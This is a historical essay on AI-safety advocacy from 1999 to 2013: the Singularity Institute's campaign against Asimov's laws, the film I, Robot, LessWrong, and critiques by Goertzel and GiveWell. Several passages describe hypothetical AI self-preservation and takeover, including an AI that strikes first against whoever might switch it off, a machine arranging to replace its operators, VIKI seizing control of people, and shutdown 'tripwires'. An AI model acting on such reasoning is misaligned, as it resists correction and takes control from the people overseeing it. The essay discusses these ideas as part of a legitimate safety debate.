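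The same assumption makes the laws adversarial, since they restrain a machine that presumably wants to do something else. This objection dated back to at least 1999, when Yudkowsky told the extropians that Asimov's laws were "a really, really bad idea" and referred them to his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. A list member, Dan Fabulich, summarised the argument that November in an exchange with Ross Finlayson, *Re: Asimov Laws* (1999). He explained that putting an absolute law into a reasonably intelligent AI takes more than one line of code, because the designer also needs code that prevents the AI from changing that line, and that code needs protection too. If the AI wants to get rid of the law, the designer has to keep adding safeguards against something that may become more intelligent than the designer, and it can try to defeat each one.

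The argument about locks is strong when applied to an AI that can rewrite itself, which is what the Institute had in mind, but weak when applied to a machine on a factory floor. A Slashdot reader who had worked for an industrial robot company said that the First Law was paramount there, as far as anyone could implement it. The company considered freezing a less serious fault than an unexpected movement, which could hurt someone. The engineers also put self-protection above obedience, because people often gave orders that would have wrecked the robot. Simple constraints are useful for such machines, and the press release did not say that the Institute was worried about a different kind.

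*Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) had examined the laws seriously before the Institute did, analysing their implications for information technology in two issues of *IEEE Computer*, a professional magazine. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson later criticised the laws from within the field of machine ethics.

### A worked example from "Runaround"

Asimov's "Runaround" already describes a failure that clearer language would not have prevented. Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that keeps them alive. Donovan casually tells a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a nearby pool. Speedy doesn't come back, and they find it running in a huge circle around the pool and quoting Gilbert and Sullivan, as if drunk.

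The area near the pool is dangerous to robots. Speedy is expensive, so the manufacturer strengthened its Third Law, which covers self-protection. The Second Law drives Speedy towards the pool, and the Third drives it away. Because Donovan gave the order without emphasis, the two drives balance at some distance from the selenium.

A small model shows how this works. Asimov gave no formula, and the equation and all the numbers here are invented for illustration. Let *r* be the robot's distance from the pool in metres. The order pulls the robot inwards with a constant strength *a*. The danger pushes it outwards with strength *b*/*r*², which grows quickly as the robot gets closer. The two are equal when

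*a* = *b*/*r*², which gives *r* = √(*b*/*a*).

Suppose that *a* is 4 and *b* is 3,600. The order and the danger then balance at √900, or 30 metres. At 20 metres the danger has a strength of 9 and the order has a strength of 4, so the robot backs away. At 60 metres the danger has fallen to 1, so the robot turns back towards the pool. It always returns to 30 metres, and because every point at that distance is equally good, it can keep circling indefinitely.

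A more urgent order with a strength of 16 would bring the robot in to 15 metres, still short of the selenium. To bring it within one metre, the order would need a strength of 3,600, which is 900 times the original. Increasing the danger moves the circle outwards. Powell and Donovan try this in the story by leaving oxalic acid, which can destroy the robot, in its path, but Speedy finds a new route. Powell then walks out into the deadly heat himself. The danger to him triggers the First Law, which overrides the other two, and Speedy rescues him.

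The laws as people usually quote them would not make Speedy circle. The Second Law outranks the Third, so the robot should walk into the danger and fetch the selenium. It circles because the laws in its brain have adjustable strengths, which the published wording leaves out, and someone at the factory turned one of them up for a sensible commercial reason. A better definition of "harm" would not have helped, because Speedy already understands every word of its instructions. A Slashdot reader described a much worse fault of the same kind, in which a software bug multiplies the rule against harming humans by a negative number and the robot tries to kill as many people as it can.

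Speedy's failure is still very different from what the Institute feared. The robot endangers Asimov's two engineers by doing too little, and they can see that it is stuck, work out what is wrong and correct it.

### VIKI's reading of the First Law

*I, Robot* takes place in Chicago in 2035, when robots do much of the city's work under the Three Laws. Del Spooner, the detective played by Will Smith, distrusts them because one rescued him from a car crash and left a twelve-year-old girl to drown. The robot had calculated that he was more likely to survive. It obeyed the First Law as well as it could, but the law does not specify whom a robot should save when it cannot save both.

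Spooner investigates the death of Alfred Lanning, the scientist who founded the company that makes the robots. He suspects Sonny, a robot Lanning built with the ability to choose whether to follow the laws. Meanwhile, the company's newest robots start destroying the older models, then impose a curfew and attack anyone who resists. Spooner discovers that VIKI, the company's central computer, controls the new robots through their network connection.

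VIKI still reasons from the Three Laws. The First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, and she applies this clause to humanity as a whole instead of to each person. She predicts that people, left to themselves, will cause their own extinction, so she concludes that standing by would break the law and that she must take control of people to protect them. She considers anyone who fights back an acceptable loss because she values the human race above the individual.

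The doubtful step is the change from "a human being" to humanity, which Asimov had made himself. In his story "The Evitable Conflict", computers that manage the world economy generalise the First Law in this way, and he later made the idea explicit as the Zeroth Law, under which a robot may not harm humanity or allow it to come to harm. Tymes had noticed in May that an AI that regarded its own deactivation as one of the greatest possible harms to humanity would have a reason to strike first at anyone who might switch it off. He thought it might do so without violence, for example by getting the person fired. Good had imagined a similar machine in 1970, which arranges to have its human operators replaced.

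The film thus supports the Institute's case better than the press release implied. VIKI forcibly turns people into something like Ames's coddled infants. Sonny, the one robot free to disobey the laws, helps to defeat her, which fits Anissimov's claim that an AI could be an independent moral agent. The ending is less helpful to the Institute, because Spooner destroys VIKI by injecting microscopic machines into her core, and all the other robots immediately return to normal. The Institute believed that nobody could stop a computer that took over, but an audience could reasonably leave the cinema believing that such a takeover might happen and that a brave policeman could stop it.

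Jeff Vintar wrote the film's script in 1995 as a murder mystery called *Hardwired*, with no connection to Asimov. He added the Three Laws after the studio decided to use the title *I, Robot*. The Institute used the film to correct a public misunderstanding. Yudkowsky later objected to arguing about AI from fiction at all.

### Objections and replies

The most common complaint on Slashdot was that Asimov already knew the laws were flawed. One of the first commenters wrote that Asimov had published about a hundred stories exploring how the laws could go wrong, and had done all he could to show that they were not perfect.

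The Institute agreed. Its May appeal had credited Asimov with exploring the laws' failures and presented the campaign as a continuation of his work. But the July press release described the laws only as principles "intended for ensuring that robots help, but never harm, humans" and left out his criticism of them, so his readers understandably felt the need to defend him.

Another Slashdot commenter gave a better reply, having met people who had never read the stories and thought the laws were real. Earlier, the novelist Robert Sawyer had reported that readers of his book *Golden Fleece* kept asking him about the laws because they thought AI researchers followed them. Sawyer (1991) told them in *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* that researchers did not. The campaign was useful to people like these, but anyone who knew the stories well could learn little from it.

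Some readers defended the laws. One pointed out that in several of the stories the English sentences are only shorthand for mathematical rules too complicated to put into words. Another argued that critics assume "harm" must have a simple definition because the law is a simple sentence. He wrote that stopping people from crossing the street or living normally would harm them psychologically, so a robot that understood harm properly would leave them alone. It would consider the size and probability of each harm and choose the action with the smallest total.

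This is a good answer to the image of a robot snatching cigarettes, but it gives up most of what made the laws attractive. It replaces three short rules with a calculation over every possible harm to everyone, and someone must choose the weights. The same reader wanted the robot to give humanity's welfare slightly more weight than any one person's, so that it could report a thief to the police. With a larger weight and a more pessimistic forecast, the same calculation gives VIKI's result.

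Two other Slashdot readers disagreed about whether greater intelligence would make robots safer. The first reasoned that it would, because a robot can only avoid harm it foresees. The second replied that in Asimov's stories the most intelligent robots are the most likely to start putting humanity above individual humans. Both could be right, because a more intelligent machine makes fewer mistakes but also finds more ways to interpret its instructions.

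Professional AI researchers had a different objection, that nobody needed to worry yet. *New Scientist* asked two of them about the laws shortly after the film opened, in a report that survives as Protein's *Asimov's Moral Code For Robots*. Alan Bundy of Edinburgh University said the difficulty was building something that could understand the laws at all, which was "well beyond the state of the art at the moment". For the time being, engineers could only build in rules at a simple level, as they already did with industrial robots.

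Steve Grand, who was trying to teach a simple robot called Lucy, thought the laws were "about as relevant to robotics as leeches are to modern medicine". He said they came from a time when people believed that intelligence could be programmed in as a series of logical propositions. He expected robots to learn right and wrong "like the rest of us", and progress to come in sudden, unpredictable lurches.

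Bundy and Anissimov disagreed about how early to start safety research. Bundy's remark is compatible with Anissimov's claim, which was only that AI would very likely arrive at some point. But if safety research takes decades and progress comes in lurches, as Grand believed, then waiting until machines can understand the laws may leave too little time. The press release did not estimate how long the research would take or when machines would reach that point, so readers could not judge the urgency. Grand's robots could also learn the wrong rule, a problem Yudkowsky would warn Hibbard about two years later.

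The most awkward question for the Institute was whether Friendly AI was just the Three Laws under another name. Both are meant to make a powerful machine treat people well, and if the word "harm" hides enormous complexity, so do "friendly" and "humane". Yudkowsky was making the same complaint about Hibbard's proposal that machines should love people.

The Institute answered that a Friendly AI would have good goals of its own and would not need restraining. In the bulletin, Yudkowsky held up Gandhi and Martin Luther King as moral archetypes. A person can recognise Gandhi as better than himself and try to improve, and Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could do the same, matching or surpassing such people morally. He had also just published *Collective Volition*, which proposed a process for working out people's true preferences from evidence about what they do. Unlike a machine bound by a fixed list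 of prohibitions, such an AI would have reason to correct a bad definition of harm rather than exploit it.

Friendly AI was also unfinished. Emerson had written in his May bulletin that "a great deal of work remains to be done" on the theory of Friendliness, and that the Institute would not start building an AI until the theory was complete enough. In his press release two months later, he contrasted the dangerous laws with the Institute's "detailed approach", which used "advanced technical research". Friendly AI was more than a new name for the laws, but in July 2004 it was still a research aim, and the Institute had no working alternative to offer.

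### Circulation and persuasion

The Wikipedia article reproduced in *Yudkowsky* calls asimovlaws.com "a success" because people discussed it widely and Slashdot linked to it. The site met that standard. The comment counter on the Slashdot story reached 639, and the film earned $52.2 million in its first weekend, so the subject was in the news.

The comments are weaker evidence of interest in the Institute. The story was mainly a film review, and many readers used it to discuss the script, the soundtrack and Will Smith. One reader who looked at the site called it "poorly organized", and another complained that it glossed over the fact that Asimov's robots have the laws hard-wired into their brains. The reader who sounded most alarmed wrote that humanity could not afford to pursue AI much further without rethinking it philosophically, but he was afraid that machines would rise up if people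 denied them rights. Yudkowsky had been trying since 2001 to get people to abandon this idea of AI as a resentful slave.

Evidence that anyone changed their mind is very hard to find. The clearest case predates the campaign. In another message from the 1999 exchange, on a transhumanist mailing list, Fabulich said that Yudkowsky's arguments against the laws had "convinced me", while Finlayson still found the laws well-founded but promised to read the arguments. On Physics Forums in 2004, Ontoplankton was trying to interest others in safety, but already believed it would become extremely important.

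Donations may be indirect evidence of the campaign's effect. The Institute's matching grant ran from July to October and raised $35,000, a large sum for an organisation that had collected about $9,000 in two months that spring. But donors had known about the grant drive since May, the matching itself encouraged them to give, and most of the Institute's supporters were already transhumanists and futurists. No evidence links the donations to the website. The campaign is also absent from the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, whose entries for 2004 cover two staff appointments, a paper, a conference and the creation of a Wikipedia page.

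*New Scientist* reported in the same month that experts considered the laws unworkable, and its article did not mention the Institute. The film gave journalists a reason to ask whether the laws would work, and they could get an answer from a university.

The idea that the campaign argued against was still common years later. In Brookings' *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* (2009), Peter W. Singer, who studied military robots, was still explaining that the laws were a plot device. After a lecture on the ethics of self-driving cars, Eden wrote in *I, Robot* (2019) that any discussion of robots killing people "inevitably returns" to Asimov's laws. In *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021), a podcast on human-robot interaction, Bartneck said that journalists and policymakers frequently answer questions about machine ethics by telling him that Asimov has already solved the problem. Nobody measured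 how many people believed this before or after July 2004, so the campaign may have reduced the number a little. It did not get rid of the idea, even among people who help decide what the public hears about AI.

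## 2006 to 2013: blogs, conferences and the dispute over whom to persuade

In July 2004 the Singularity Institute asked volunteers to hand out flyers to people going to see *I, Robot*. It moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and it increasingly looked for people who could give money, do research or lend it their reputation. By 2010 it was finding many of its recruits on LessWrong, a website where regulars told newcomers to read a very long series of essays on reasoning before arguing about AI.

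### The Singularity Summits and two donors

From December 2005 to February 2006 the technology investor Peter Thiel matched donations to the Institute up to a total of $100,000, nearly three times what its matching drive had raised in 2004. He joined its board of advisers that February. The first Singularity Summit, held at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, was a day of talks and panels on whether AI would overtake human intelligence and what would follow. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the audience included academics, entrepreneurs and futurists. The Institute held a Summit every year until 2012, usually over two days, in the Bay Area or New York.

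Many of the speakers did not share the Institute's fears. Ben Goertzel, one of the AI researchers who had endorsed *Creating Friendly AI*, spoke at the Summits. In a 2010 essay on the website of IEET, a futurist think tank, he praised the Institute for consistently inviting people who disagreed with it.

This openness made it hard to tell what the Institute's supporters believed. The Institute's advocates often named Thiel and Kurzweil as impressive backers. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, had watched both men speak at Summits and doubted that either agreed with the Institute. Karnofsky (2012) wrote that Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and that Kurzweil seemed to think safety depended on transparency and strong institutions. He thought they might support the Institute because of the Summit, or out of a general interest in ambitious technology.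 Still, Muehlhauser later credited the Summit with attracting the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote two papers on the Singularity, and Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and board member.

Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype, both funded the Institute and argued its case. Over the winter of 2010 to 2011, he and Edwin Evans matched donations up to $125,000. A few months later, Tallinn discussed the Institute with Karnofsky in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. He valued the Summit as a place to discuss and spread these ideas. He also quoted Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google and had told other developers that they should listen to Yudkowsky, even if it was annoying to admit that he was right.

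Tallinn wanted the Institute to produce tools that would make AI development safer, such as a "tripwire", a hidden mechanism that would shut an AI down if it behaved in ways its makers did not expect. He conceded that the value of such a tool was unknown because nobody knew when it would be needed. Karnofsky replied that this uncertainty was exactly his issue.

### Learning to reason before judging the risk

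In November 2006 Robin Hanson launched Overcoming Bias, a blog about the systematic errors people make when they reason. Yudkowsky wrote many of its posts, which grew into the Sequences, a series on evidence, belief, self-deception and AI that he completed in April 2009. Two months earlier he had founded LessWrong, where readers could publish their own posts and vote on each other's contributions. Anissimov's blog, Accelerating Future, was much easier to read. Its case against Asimov's laws, for example, was one paragraph long.

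A reader's post on LessWrong, *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?*, mentions in passing the reasoning behind the site. LessWrong would teach people to be more rational so that they would understand why reducing the risk from AI mattered. This assumed that most people reject the idea of dangerous superintelligence because it sounds absurd, before considering any argument for it. On this view, people who had learned to distrust that reaction and to estimate probabilities with some care could at least examine the case, and appealing directly to the public before then was a waste of effort.

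One LessWrong reader used this reasoning to explain why the site so often discussed cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival. The reader said that discussing topics people instantly dismiss gave them practice in resisting that reaction. Another reader answered that it would be better to practise on ideas that seem absurd but have plenty of data behind them. This second reader argued that a prediction like the Singularity rests mostly on other rules of thumb, so a student who comes to accept it cannot check whether the lesson has worked.

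The Institute also had a practical motive, because it had to build a movement before it could find the money and people to work on Friendly AI. Muehlhauser explained in 2012 that a team would cost at least a few million dollars a year and would need mathematicians of very rare ability. The Institute started a Visiting Fellows programme in 2009, and many of the fellows had first heard of the Institute through LessWrong. Someone who had dealt with the programme recalled that fellows earned points in an internal scoring system for votes on LessWrong and for conference papers, but none for improving how the organisation worked.

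LessWrong's readers were not a cross-section of the public, but the evidence about them is poor. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a critical post on the site, cited a poll of readers which suggested that traits associated with Asperger's syndrome were unusually common among them. The poll covered only readers who chose to answer it, and they may not have been typical. Figures for the readers' age, education or opinions about AI have the same weakness if they come from volunteers on the site. Such figures also cannot show whether the essays changed people's minds about AI or attracted people who already agreed.

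The Institute's critics doubted that better reasoning would lead people to its conclusions. Hanson was an awkward case for the Institute's theory because he had founded the blog Overcoming Bias and knew the argument well. He and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion there at length in November and December 2008, and the Institute later published the debate as a book. Both men had studied how reasoning goes wrong, but after the debate they still disagreed sharply about how fast AI would improve. If the Institute attributed every such disagreement to the other side's irrationality, no disagreement could count against its view.

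### The complaint about tone and credibility

In August 2010, a graduate student in pure mathematics published the post *Existential Risk and Public Relations*. He signed himself Jonah S. when he mentioned it on GiveWell's blog. He wanted more people to take existential risk seriously and thought the Institute was making this less likely.

Jonah S. argued that when people hear a claim they find incredible, they think less of the speaker and of whatever cause the speaker stands for, especially if the claim looks like a bid for status. He had met many clever people at graduate school who had heard of Yudkowsky, and most of them did not find him credible. His example was an interview in which Yudkowsky considered what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Yudkowsky said that Michael Vassar, the Institute's president from 2009, would take over "responsibility for seeing the planet through to safety",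 and that a colleague would look for another Yudkowsky, but that he knew of nobody else at present who could do that job. Jonah S. accepted that such a claim might be true. But listeners could not check it, and he thought some of them came away less willing to consider the danger than if they had never heard of Yudkowsky. He concluded that donating to the Institute probably increased existential risk, and advised donors to hold back until it required its staff to be more careful.

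Carl Shulman, who had played the gatekeeper in one of the AI-box games, conceded that the Institute had done the cause some harm but thought its overall effect was positive. Vassar's answer is known only from his critic's account of their correspondence, and the critic warned that he may have misunderstood. According to that account, Vassar thought anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth recruiting. Another reader asked what else Yudkowsky could say, since someone who asks rational people for donations will eventually have to tell them whether his work does more good than anyone else's.

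Vassar's reported answer takes the idea of a selected audience too far. The Institute needed mathematicians, and a mathematician was telling it that his colleagues had stopped listening. It is also reasonable to think poorly of a stranger who makes enormous claims about himself, since most such claims are false.

The opposing evidence was only one student's impression of his acquaintances, but some of the comments supported it. A newcomer wrote that the writings of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson had convinced him to take these risks much more seriously, but that the post was, if anything, an understatement. He kept seeing things on LessWrong that he expected outsiders to take for crankery. The worst was a recent quarrel in which Roko, a prominent contributor, had left the site after what the newcomer described as abuse. He thought anyone who knew LessWrong only from that episode would have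 to conclude it was some kind of cult.

Other readers then tested the idea with published checklists for identifying cults. One concluded from two of the lists that LessWrong was likely a cult. Another used the same two lists and decided that it probably was not, after counting two to four of the six signs on the first and two to six signs on the second, none of them strong. Several people saw the discussion itself as a good sign, since critics could speak freely and other members upvoted what they said.

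Jonah S. soon admitted a similar failure of his own. He had followed his post with several more, and that October, in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, he wrote that mistakes in them had damaged his credibility with the people he hoped to influence. In February 2014 he added a note to the original post, saying that he still thought its concerns were legitimate, but that he had based them on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the Institute and they no longer applied to it.

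A journalist who had interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 reacted to his manner differently from the mathematicians. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist wrote that Yudkowsky's writings had "the arrogance of the autodidact", and counted this as part of his charm. The 2008 interview had gone badly because the journalist assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil, an easy mistake given the name of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky was the main thinker.

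### Goertzel on the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel objected to the Institute's claims. He had held the title of director of research there while it helped fund OpenCog, his open-source project to build an AI with general intelligence. He was still one of its advisers in 2010, when he wrote about his work on his blog. Many commenters influenced by the Institute told him that building such a system without a proof that it was Friendly was practically the same as killing everyone. He replied with the essay that IEET published.

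He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that anyone who develops advanced AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring about the end of the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear logical argument for the claim, so he pieced one together from what its supporters said:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
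2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could quickly develop into something that has no respect for them.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, meaning that it improves itself so fast that people have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design will probably produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

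Goertzel found the first point reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether a very broad intelligence might come to feel connected with other beings. He rejected the second because human values had changed constantly through history and had survived. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a machine had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he expected machines to reach that level gradually. He had no strong opinion on the fourth point and wanted to wait for experiments.

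Goertzel agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, but he disputed the Scary Idea's claim that this was "highly likely". His doubts weaken that claim much more than they weaken the case for caution. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a hard takeoff is 50%, and that if one happens, a system not proven safe has a 60% chance of destroying humanity. The chance of catastrophe by this route is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. That would be an appalling risk and a good reason to pay for safety research, but it would not justify telling a programmer that his project will probably kill everyone.

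He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof concerns a mathematical object, while a real computer obeys physical laws that scientists sometimes revise. Nobody knew how to define "friendliness" as a goal precisely enough to prove anything about it. And he suspected that any general intelligence running on realistic computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He preferred to build simple systems first, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot maids, and to study their ethics along with their intelligence. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over other technologies.

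The two sides disagreed most sharply about whether these early experiments would be safe. The experiments would be dangerous if a hard takeoff could begin from a system that seemed harmless, but if it could not, refusing to run them would mean giving up the best source of knowledge about the problem. Goertzel also considered the harm of delay, since he expected advanced AI to cure diseases that were killing people every day.

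A LessWrong reader replied that Goertzel had misstated the second point. The main worry was that it is very hard to give a machine roughly human values in the first place, and that programmers underestimate this and settle for crude substitutes. Human values may well be as robust as Goertzel thought, but that does not help a machine that never had them. In 2012 Muehlhauser dropped the third point, arguing that the danger did not depend on a hard takeoff because machines that people can copy and modify freely will end up doing most tasks, and will not necessarily do what people want.

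The two men also debated each other in public. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began with views the two transhumanists shared, including that technology could prevent involuntary death and that humanity was on a risky course. Six years after the campaign around *I, Robot*, Goertzel, an adviser to the Institute, noted with relief that its central warning, the Scary Idea, had not spread beyond a small part of the futurist community.

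### GiveWell's assessment

GiveWell advised donors on which charities did the most good, and its readers kept asking about the Institute. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short blog post that June, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. He did not think a donation to the Institute would do much good, but he promised to learn more and attend that year's Summit.

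He had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them. His full assessment, which he published on LessWrong on 11 May 2012, was the most thorough criticism the Institute had received. He made three objections to the Institute's argument.

His first objection was that a supposedly Friendly AI would itself be extraordinarily dangerous. He imagined that the Institute had built one, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument for its safety. He put the chance of disaster when someone switched it on at over 90%. The programmers might have implemented their values wrongly, implemented them correctly without seeing that the values themselves led to catastrophe, or given the machine a faulty picture of the world. He quoted a LessWrong contributor, Wei Dai, who had pointed out that even after decades of practice, cryptographers still publish security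 proofs that are wrong or that prove the wrong thing. An AI's designers would not have decades of practice, because they could not test the theory first.

Muehlhauser agreed with nearly all of this and added other ways to fail. The Institute had always said that Friendly AI was very hard. The objection matters only if there is a safer alternative, and Karnofsky proposed one in his second objection.

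Karnofsky distinguished a "tool" from an "agent", using Google Maps as his example of a tool. Both work out which action would score highest by some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it with the reasons and the alternatives and leaves the decision to the user. Google Maps has no goal of getting users to take a particular road, so it has no reason to deceive them. Karnofsky thought that almost all existing software worked as a tool, and that a very intelligent tool could help people solve the problem of Friendliness before anyone built an agent. He complained that the Institute assumed any advanced AI would be an agent.

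Yudkowsky thanked Karnofsky for the criticism and answered this point at length in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He also gave a shorter answer in the comments on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He did not deny that a tool might be somewhat safer, but he thought that getting the mathematics right for a tool "isn't much easier even if it 'sounds safer' in English". Another commenter's explanation was that people who follow a tool's large, complicated plan without understanding it have effectively let the tool act.

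A systems administrator in the same discussion described how the distinction breaks down in ordinary work. He would write a program to answer a question and, once its answers were reliable, let it act on them with as little human input as possible, because he had other things to do. He had learned to do this safely only through long experience and many errors.

Karnofsky had anticipated the objection that people would turn tools into agents to gain an advantage. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was security against reckless people. Muehlhauser warned that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. That warning supports Karnofsky's point about security as much as it supports the Institute's own programme. The administrator's story answers Karnofsky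 better because the administrator was not reckless, and a careful person who gradually hands over decisions could use a good theory of what makes an agent safe.

Karnofsky's third objection was that the Institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen. It assumed a sudden jump from specialised programs to a machine that was better than people at everything. He thought it more likely that specialised AI would first change the world so much that earlier theories became useless, and compared the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet existed. He estimated a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly AI would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant. Muehlhauser answered that the Institute was not committed to one forecast and wanted to train experts who could judge which research would still be useful as AI changed. Karnofsky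 accepted that this weakened his objection, but said that a broader mission required more evidence that the organisation was exceptionally good.

He did not see that evidence. The Institute published little for its size, and its staff seemed busier with LessWrong and rationality training than with research. It had not won the endorsements that such an important claim should attract if argued well. In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. He was also unimpressed by its confidence in its own rationality. He compared the Sequences to enjoyable essays on what makes a good basketball player, which do not show that their author can play.

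### Small probabilities and Pascal's Mugging

Some supporters told Karnofsky that none of this mattered, because the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He called this a case of Pascal's Mugging, by which he meant that someone describes an enormous benefit and treats its size as settling the matter, even though the benefit seems very unlikely and nobody can say how unlikely.

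Nick Beckstead had challenged him on this in 2010, in the comments on GiveWell's blog. In some American states a voter has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and nobody thinks that voting is foolish for that reason. Beckstead then imagined an effort with the same small chance of lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point. The expected reduction is

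1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

With seven billion people alive, that would save seven lives on average, even without counting future generations. Beckstead found it plausible that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could achieve as much.

Karnofsky said that he would gladly pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. But he had no reliable figure for the Institute, and he suspected that people cannot assign a low enough probability to a vague story. Beckstead had shown that a small probability can be worth acting on but, as he acknowledged, he had not shown that a donation to the Institute had even that small probability of helping.

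Yudkowsky and Vassar also rejected the argument from tiny chances, and Muehlhauser insisted that the probability of a large effect was not tiny. Yet Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he had met based their case for donating primarily on that argument.

### The turn to mathematics

Muehlhauser had read Karnofsky's criticism before it appeared and largely accepted the part about management. He said that when he became executive director and telephoned the Institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation. He had hoped that other people could run it while he did research and wrote the Sequences, but they had not succeeded either.

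Many of the repairs came before the criticism. An intern, Amy Willey Labenz, had discovered the theft in November 2009, and the Institute put her in charge of compliance the next month. By 2012 it had consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people checked them regularly. Muehlhauser joined the staff in September 2011 and took charge in November. The Institute's strategic plan also dates from 2011. Karnofsky called it an improvement but found no clear measures of success in it, only basic tasks such as a new website and vague aims such as publishing more papers.

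The new papers looked much more like ordinary scholarship than *Creating Friendly AI* had. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), a chapter in an academic collection, drew on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are hard to specify. The Institute also began to hand its other work to separate organisations. On 8 May 2012, three days before Karnofsky's post, it announced the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which took over the training in reasoning.

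The Institute gave up most of its public outreach in the winter of 2012 to 2013. In November 2012 it held its first workshop on logic, probability and self-reference. On 6 December Singularity University, a Silicon Valley teaching organisation, announced that it had bought the Summit. Some supporters welcomed the sale because it would free the Institute to do research, while others feared that the conference would focus less on the long term under its new owner. Anissimov, who had promoted the campaign against Asimov's laws, left in January 2013. On 30 January the Institute renamed itself MIRI, dropping the word "Singularity", which had led a journalist to mistake Yudkowsky for a follower of Kurzweil.

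MIRI continued some public outreach. In February 2013 it published Muehlhauser's introductory book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, and its new mission statement still included raising awareness. But it no longer had a large public event or an employee whose main job was publicity.

In October 2013, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky explained the change to Karnofsky, to Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student working on AI, and to Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who had not yet moved into AI research. Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), records several reasons. Muehlhauser thought that nobody else would do the technical work, and that some questions of strategy would only become clear to people who tried to design a safe system. Technical problems also attracted more brilliant people than strategy did and gave MIRI better access to universities. Other groups,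 including CFAR and Bostrom's institute at Oxford, had taken over the community-building and strategic research.

Yudkowsky preferred mathematics to experiment because tests are informative only about conditions like those of the test. If 1,000 independent draws from a barrel with an unchanging mixture produce no failures, the next draw is very unlikely to fail. But when an AI that has behaved well in 10,000 simulations first acts in the real world, the conditions have changed, and the AI may have rewritten itself since the tests. He doubted that statistical testing alone could give even 90% confidence in a superintelligence. Steinhardt was not convinced that safety had to come from the ground up, or that mathematicians had the best skills for the work.

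Neither Muehlhauser nor Yudkowsky mentioned the 2012 assessment among his reasons. According to the timeline of MIRI's history, the assessment prompted the Institute to reflect on its research priorities, but the timeline does not connect it with any particular decision. Karnofsky may have had more influence earlier, when he questioned the Institute's staff about endorsements and measurable achievements in February 2011, before Muehlhauser arrived and before the strategic plan. The wish for better access to universities also resembles what Jonah S. had asked for, although Muehlhauser did not credit him.

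The critics were probably not the main cause of the Institute's new direction. Goertzel had advised it to experiment with simple systems, and Karnofsky had predicted that any theory of Friendliness would most likely prove irrelevant. MIRI improved its management much as Karnofsky wanted, but then concentrated on the theory that both men doubted. Yudkowsky told the meeting that he now wanted to gather people who would do the research themselves, rather than people who would influence others.

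## 2007 to 2015: warnings against science fiction and the advocates' own stories

In July 2004 the Singularity Institute used the publicity for a Hollywood film to talk about AI. In 2007 Yudkowsky told people to stop reasoning about AI from films, and in 2008 he published a science fiction story about AI. He later wrote a Harry Potter novel that brought LessWrong hundreds of readers.

The attack on science fiction and the advocates' own stories probably had the same cause. Most people already had a picture of dangerous machines from films, and Yudkowsky thought it was wrong. He had to dispel it before they would listen to his argument. But the argument was abstract, and few outsiders were likely to work through anything like *Creating Friendly AI*, whereas a story could give them a better picture.

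### The argument against fictional evidence

Yudkowsky first used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's glossary entry of the same name. He had therefore named the mistake before the Institute launched its campaign around *I, Robot*. He published the full argument on 16 October 2007 in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*.

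Yudkowsky wrote that more than half the time, people responded to the subject of advanced AI by mentioning the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. None of them thought the films were true, but he argued that a story can distort people's judgement even if they don't believe any of it.

He began with the difference between storytelling and forecasting. Bostrom had asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. That outcome may be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots, but it would not be much fun to watch. A careful viewer could try to correct for the bias toward entertaining stories, for instance by expecting fewer happy endings in real life.

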